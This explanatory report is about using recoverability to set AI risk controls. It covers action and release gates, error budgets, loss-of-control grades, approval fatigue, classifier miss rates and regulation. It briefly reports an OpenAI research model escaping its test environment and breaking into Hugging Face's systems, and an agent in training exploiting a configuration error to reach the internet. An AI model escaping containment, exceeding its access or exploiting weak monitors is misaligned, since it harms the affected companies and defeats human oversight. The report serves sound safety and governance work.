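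Stopping an AI system can also damage what people need for recovery. Gruetzemacher considers shutting down networks or power supplies to contain an out-of-control system, which could disrupt food supplies and medical care while the shutdown lasted. He suggests doing this only when the damage from the incident is roughly comparable to the damage the shutdown would cause. Restoring the networks before removing the threat would bring back the original danger.

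### Grading loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher's classification first separates these two cases. People need plans for containment and recovery in the first case, but such plans are useless when control can't be regained, so he recommends changing systems in advance to make recovery possible. For example, robots could be designed to stop working unless people regularly renewed a cryptographic authorization that software couldn't bypass.

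In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) grade incidents by severity and persistence. They reviewed 130 works and found 12 scenarios concrete enough to estimate their economic cost.

| Grade | Meaning | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that is easy to contain, below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can eventually contain | 8 |
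| Strict loss of control | Maximum harm that is permanent, such as extinction | 4 |

Persistence here means how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing, not how hard it is to repair the damage. Stix and colleagues compare stopping the harm to stopping a row of falling dominoes without standing the fallen ones back up. They classify a coding agent's deletion of an entire production database as a deviation because regaining control was simple. It would still be a deviation even if the data could never be recovered. A leaked secret can likewise have low persistence and still be irreversible.

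They cite evidence that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions cause more economic damage, which is a good reason to consider duration when judging severity. But they use the same cost estimate for both measures, so their graph can't separate a brief event with lasting effects from a long, mild one. They also don't estimate how likely any scenario is, so their grades can help a government decide what to prepare for, but not how much to spend on preventing each scenario.

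### Deciding where probability matters most

The strong form of the proposal fails when losses are permanent, but under the weak form a company can use such losses to decide where to concentrate its limited testing. Suppose an agent can take 50 kinds of action, and mistakes in three of them would be irrecoverable. The company can do 60,000 test runs. If it divides them equally, each action gets 1,200 runs, and a result with no failures bounds the action's failure rate at 1 in 400. If it uses them all on the three dangerous actions, each gets 20,000 runs and the bound is about 1 in 6,700. The company then relies on detection and repair for the other 47. If even 1 in 6,700 is too high for an action, the company can bar the agent from taking it, since much lower failure rates are hard to measure.

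This works only if the company knows which mistakes are irrecoverable. Crane thought PocketOS's data was gone, but Railway had another copy. The producers of *The Challenge Sverige* had a backup that turned out not to work.

Even a small chance that a backup will fail can matter. Suppose recovering a database costs $500 and losing it permanently costs $1 million. If the backup has a 1% chance of failing, the average loss from backup failure is $10,000 per incident, or 20 times the cost of recovery. That average falls to $500 only if the backup fails no more than once in 2,000 restores. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 6,000 restores without a failure. A company that assesses recoverability first may therefore still have to estimate how often a rare failure occurs, but for the backup instead of the agent.

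Treating every doubtful action as irrecoverable is safer but spreads the testing more thinly. If 30 of the 50 actions are doubtful, each gets 2,000 runs and the bound rises to about 1 in 670. Checking whether the backups work is then probably a better use of money than testing the agent more, because each action moved out of the doubtful group leaves more runs for the rest.

Nobody can run such a check for the largest losses. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say it is an open question how likely a collapse of civilization is to be permanent. They see a stronger case for investing in resilience if permanent collapse is likely, and for focusing on risks that could cause extinction in other ways if people would almost certainly rebuild.

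## Using recoverability to decide what an agent may do

A company can forbid the few actions where a mistake would be permanent and ruinous, but it still needs a rule for everything else its agent does. Recoverability can inform that rule both in an action gate, which determines within seconds whether a single action goes ahead, and in a release gate, which determines over weeks or months how much work the agent gets.

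### Gates for single actions

An action gate needs four inputs: the action's reversibility class, its undo window, the probability that it is a mistake, and the loss if it is. The gate can then let the action proceed, save the current state before letting it proceed, ask a person, or refuse.

Asking takes time, so it isn't always worthwhile. If p is the chance of a mistake, L the loss it would cause, h the share of mistakes that the reviewer catches and k the cost of a review, asking pays off when

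h × p × L > k

Suppose a wholesaler has an agent that manages customer accounts. A review takes two minutes of an employee's time, which costs $2, and catches half of all mistakes. Asking for a review then pays off when p × L is more than $4.

| Proposed action | Can anyone undo it? | p | L | p × L | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an address | Nothing changes | – | – | – | Proceed |
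| Change an address | Yes, with a copy of the old one | 1% | $20 | $0.20 | Save the old address first |
| Refund $50 | By charging the customer again | 1% | $50 | $0.50 | Proceed |
| Refund $900 | By charging the customer again | 1% | $900 | $9 | Ask |
| Email a price list | No | 0.5% | $4,500 | $22.50 | Ask |
| Wipe a disk that looks unused | No | 0.1% | $1 million | $1,000 | Refuse |

The two refunds are in the same reversibility class, but only the larger one justifies a review. Reviewing 300 refunds of $50 would cost $600 and prevent about $75 of losses. For compensable actions like these, Waghmare and Sufi suggest either having the agent ask for approval or giving it a pre-approved budget. The wholesaler could cap the monthly total of small refunds, which would also limit the damage if the agent began refunding everyone.

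The $20 loss for a wrong address is the cost of redelivering a parcel. Without a copy of the old address, staff might need an extra hour to find the right one, so saving a copy is worthwhile if it is kept until someone notices the mistake.

For the disk, even an approved request would carry an expected loss of $500 to save perhaps $100 in storage. The gate should block the request until someone has copied the disk.

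The chance of a mistake, p, is usually the least certain input. An agent's stated confidence is weak evidence, because an agent that has misread a request will probably report high confidence in the wrong answer. Records of similar actions are better evidence. Without them, a company can calculate the value of p at which its decision would change. For the price list, this is $4/$4,500, or one mistake in 1,125 emails, so the gate should ask for approval unless the company has good evidence that mistakes are rarer than that.

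Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that sorts its coding agent's actions into three tiers. Tools that only read or search run freely. So do edits to files inside the project, because developers can review them through version control. An AI classifier checks everything else, such as system commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong explanation can't influence it. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

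The classifier also uses the current state of the files. Before a Git command that could discard uncommitted work, it receives information about whether any exists, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Auto mode blocks actions more often than it requests human approval. This suits coding, where an agent can usually do the job another way. But the wholesaler's agent has no safer way to pay a customer $900, so its gate has to request approval.

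### Gates for releases

In site reliability engineering, Google's approach to running large systems, engineers use an *error budget* to decide when to stop changing an online service. A service with a target of 99.9% availability can be down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Developers can keep releasing changes until those minutes run out, after which they can release only urgent fixes.

Minutes of downtime are the wrong unit for an agent, which can issue wrong refunds while running perfectly. Money works better. Suppose the wholesaler accepts losses of $3,000 a quarter and plans to expand the agent's work from 200 tasks a month to 1,000 and then to 2,000. It sets three conditions for each step:

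- In an unannounced drill, staff restore the customer records within four hours without losing later legitimate edits.
- The expected loss at the next stage is no more than $1,000 a month.
- Some of the quarter's error budget remains.

The first drill takes six hours, three of which staff spend waiting for a manager to approve the restore. The company lets the engineer on duty approve restores, the second drill takes three hours, and the agent moves up to 1,000 tasks a month. With the probabilities from the action gate, its expected losses are:

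| Action | Number per 1,000 tasks | Expected mistakes after any review | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up an address | 60 | 0 | $0 |
| Changing an address | 600 | 6 | $120 |
| Refunding $50 | 300 | 3 | $150 |
| Refunding $900 | 20 | 0.1 | $90 |
| Emailing a price list | 20 | 0.05 | $225 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9.15 | $585 |

In a typical month of 1,000 tasks, six wrong addresses and three wrong refunds cost the company $270. The expected loss at 2,000 tasks is $1,170 a month, and more than half of it comes from large refunds and leaked price lists. A month of 1,000 tasks has an 86% chance of including neither. Doubling the typical loss gives only $540, which is well within the limit, so a release gate that relied only on observed losses would let the agent expand too soon.

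The company then restricts the agent to sending price lists to addresses already on the client's file. If this cuts the chance of a misdirected list from 0.5% to 0.1%, the expected loss at 2,000 tasks falls to $810 a month, and the company can expand its use of the agent.

Bad luck would stop expansion less often under a quarterly budget than a monthly one. With a monthly budget of $1,000, one wrong $900 refund on top of the usual $540 would stop expansion, and bad luck alone would do this in about one month in five. A quarterly budget of $3,000 would run out through bad luck in about one quarter in six. A faulty update that caused 150 wrong addresses would use up the whole $3,000, even though staff could correct every one.

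A budget measured in money shouldn't cover deaths or other harm that no payment can offset. The allowance for such harm is zero, so a single case halts expansion.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out a release gate for the company's own models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model starts in an isolated research environment, then goes to employees, and finally to outside users. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. OpenAI said it had held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards.

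### The value of waiting

A gate should be stricter about irreversible choices, even when their average result looks good, because more information may arrive later. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) both showed this. For example, if a developer leaves a natural area alone this year, people can still choose next year whether to build on it, but building now removes that choice.

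Suppose an agent proposes deleting an archive of old invoices that costs $1,000 a year to store. There is a 10% chance that a tax audit will require the invoices in the second year, and not having them would cost the company $15,000. The company will know by the end of the first year whether there will be an audit.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected gain over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the archive | – | $0 |
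| Delete it now | 2 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $15,000 | $500 |
| Wait a year, then delete it if there is no audit | 0.9 × $1,000 | $900 |

A company that compared only keeping and deleting the archive would delete it now and, on average, end up $400 worse off than if it had waited. Waiting is worth more only because of what the company learns about the audit during the first year. If it learned nothing, deleting the archive in the second year would save $1,000 but lose $1,500 on average, so the company would keep the archive and gain nothing. Being able to use the news about the audit is therefore worth $900. Arrow and Fisher called this a quasi-option value.

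Waiting is sometimes the worse choice. If missing invoices would cost only $10,000, deleting the archive now would gain $1,000 on average, compared with $900 for waiting. Delay can also cause permanent harm, for example when a patient needs treatment.

A company learns little about an agent's mistakes by leaving it switched off, so a small first stage of 200 tasks can be better than waiting. The company can learn from those tasks while it still has staff who could take the work back. For single actions, delayed deletion, like Railway's 48-hour window, is a cheap way to keep a deletion reversible for a limited time.

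### What existing rules require

Two sets of EU rules and OpenAI's framework include the reversibility of a harm as a factor, but none appears to require a company to measure how long recovery takes.

Article 7 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission add uses of AI to the Act's list of high-risk uses. The rules for that list apply from 2 December 2027. Under Article 7(2), the Commission must consider several factors, including how far an outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the available technical solutions. Outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights don't count as easily reversible, so a hospital couldn't argue that a harmful treatment decision was easy to reverse because staff later corrected the record. This factor only helps the Commission decide which uses are high-risk, and doesn't oblige anyone to measure how long recovery takes.

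Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its appendix on systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, lists features that make a risk more systemic, including harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse and harm that can develop faster than people can respond. The Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities, but a company that reports on time can still take months to repair the damage.

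OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary of how it follows the Code, bases decisions about remaining risk on the scale and probability of harm. It describes how staff detect, investigate and contain incidents, but gives no time limit for restoring anything.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to considering recoverability first. OpenAI reserves its closest tracking for dangers that meet five criteria: they must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A harm meets the last criterion if people feel it at once or if no feasible measure can remedy it, so a sudden harm qualifies even if people could repair it. Apart from requiring a plausible path to the harm, OpenAI applies these criteria before it evaluates how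 likely the harm is. This resembles the weak form of the proposal, although the last criterion takes into account only whether a remedy exists, not how long it would take.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In July, one of OpenAI's research models had escaped from its test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was still using the framework's tiers in November, when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes.

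OpenAI's November statement doesn't seem to add a recovery time either, but it does include a stop time. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and uses about 20% extra computing power.

The 35-second limit applies only after someone has decided to intervene, so it covers neither the time people take to decide nor the repair. In September, an agent in training used a configuration error to send questions to a chatbot on the internet. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The company then paused training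 and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, 11 days after the incident, while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

Regulators can require more than this. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already makes banks and other financial firms set recovery time objectives and test their recovery plans.

### People who approve by habit

An approval gate depends on someone reading the request. Anthropic found in February 2026 that people approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience with Claude Code. According to Blockchain News, new users ran it with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

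The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users still pay attention, but they seem to supervise the agent as it works instead of approving actions in advance. Anthropic notes that part of the change may be users choosing the settings they prefer, since Claude Code's default settings at the time required approval for every action. Supervision works well for a file edit that developers can reverse, but it is too late to interrupt an agent once it has sent an email.

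The evidence that individual approvals are unreliable is stronger. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission requests. It also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The testers also had no data of their own to lose, so people working on live systems may be more careful.

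Figures this low would change the wholesaler's gate. With h at 13.6% instead of 50%, reviewing a $900 refund saves only $1.22 on average, less than the $2 the review costs. Reviewing a price list still saves $3.06, but with h at 5% it saves only $1.13, which is also less than the cost. A gate that requires review of everything therefore makes each review less valuable, including reviews of the emails that matter most.

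One remedy is for the agent to ask for approval of whole plans instead of single steps. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. The wholesaler's agent could show an employee one list of clients and the price list each would receive, instead of asking about every email.

Another remedy is automatic screening. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so together they would have stopped 943. The classifier was less accurate in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real harmful actions that agents had attempted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

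### Carelessness and redefined targets

People may take more risks if they know that they can repair the damage. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that compulsory safety features in cars led people to drive less carefully, though later studies have generally found a smaller effect. How much this matters for an agent depends on the residual loss. Suppose faster recovery cuts each failure from five hours to one, at $100 an hour:

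| Residual loss per failure | Total loss per failure before | After | Rise in failures that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $500 | $100 | 400% |
| $500 | $1,000 | $600 | 67% |
| $4,500 | $5,000 | $4,600 | 9% |

Carelessness is unlikely to make failures five times as common, so faster recovery is almost certainly worthwhile in the top row. In the bottom row, a small decline in care would cancel the benefit. An error budget counters this decline if it includes every failure, even those that staff repair quickly, because a careless team then loses its permission to expand.

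A company can also meet a recovery target by redefining "recovered". The checker takes an hour and a half to reduce the number of wrong records from 100 to five. Raising the acceptable number to 50 would cut the official recovery time to 21 minutes, even though the checker would correct records no faster. Staff could also close an incident once the agent is running again, even though customers' addresses are still wrong in the records.

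The company can make this harder by defining the acceptable state before any incident and having someone outside the agent's team confirm each recovery. It should also report the residual loss alongside the recovery time and count reopened incidents. If staff reopen 10 of 40 closed incidents within a week, the recovery times for those 10 were wrong.

### Useful work that gates block

The drawbacks of strict gates can outweigh the harm they prevent. When POLAR refused actions with low reversibility scores, for example, stronger agents often did worse at their tasks. Kang and colleagues also built a version that responds to a low score by asking the user to confirm and another that only keeps a log, but they report comparative task results only for the version that refuses.

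A second check can greatly reduce the number of wrongly blocked actions. Anthropic reports that the fast first stage of auto mode's classifier blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees, and that a slower second stage, which re-examined the blocked actions, cut this to 0.4%. At that rate, an agent that takes 100 such actions still has a 33% chance of at least one wrong block, but it usually only has to retry. The second stage also let more harmful actions through, which raised the miss rate on real cases to 17%.

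When Waghmare and Sufi added the option of saving the earlier state before a change to their replay of recorded agent runs, approval requests in harmless runs fell only from 1,904 to 1,903. The option applied to just 15 file changes in the whole set, nearly all in runs with planted attacks. An agent that mostly edits private files would benefit more.

A company can also relax a gate as evidence accumulates. The wholesaler asks about $900 refunds because it puts the chance of a mistake at 1%, and asking stops being worthwhile once that chance falls below $4/$900, or 0.44%. An assessor who started with no evidence and considered every error rate equally likely would reach that estimate after about 225 correct refunds in a row. Reaching 95% confidence that the chance is below 0.44% would take 675 correct refunds, or about 17 months at 40 large refunds a month.
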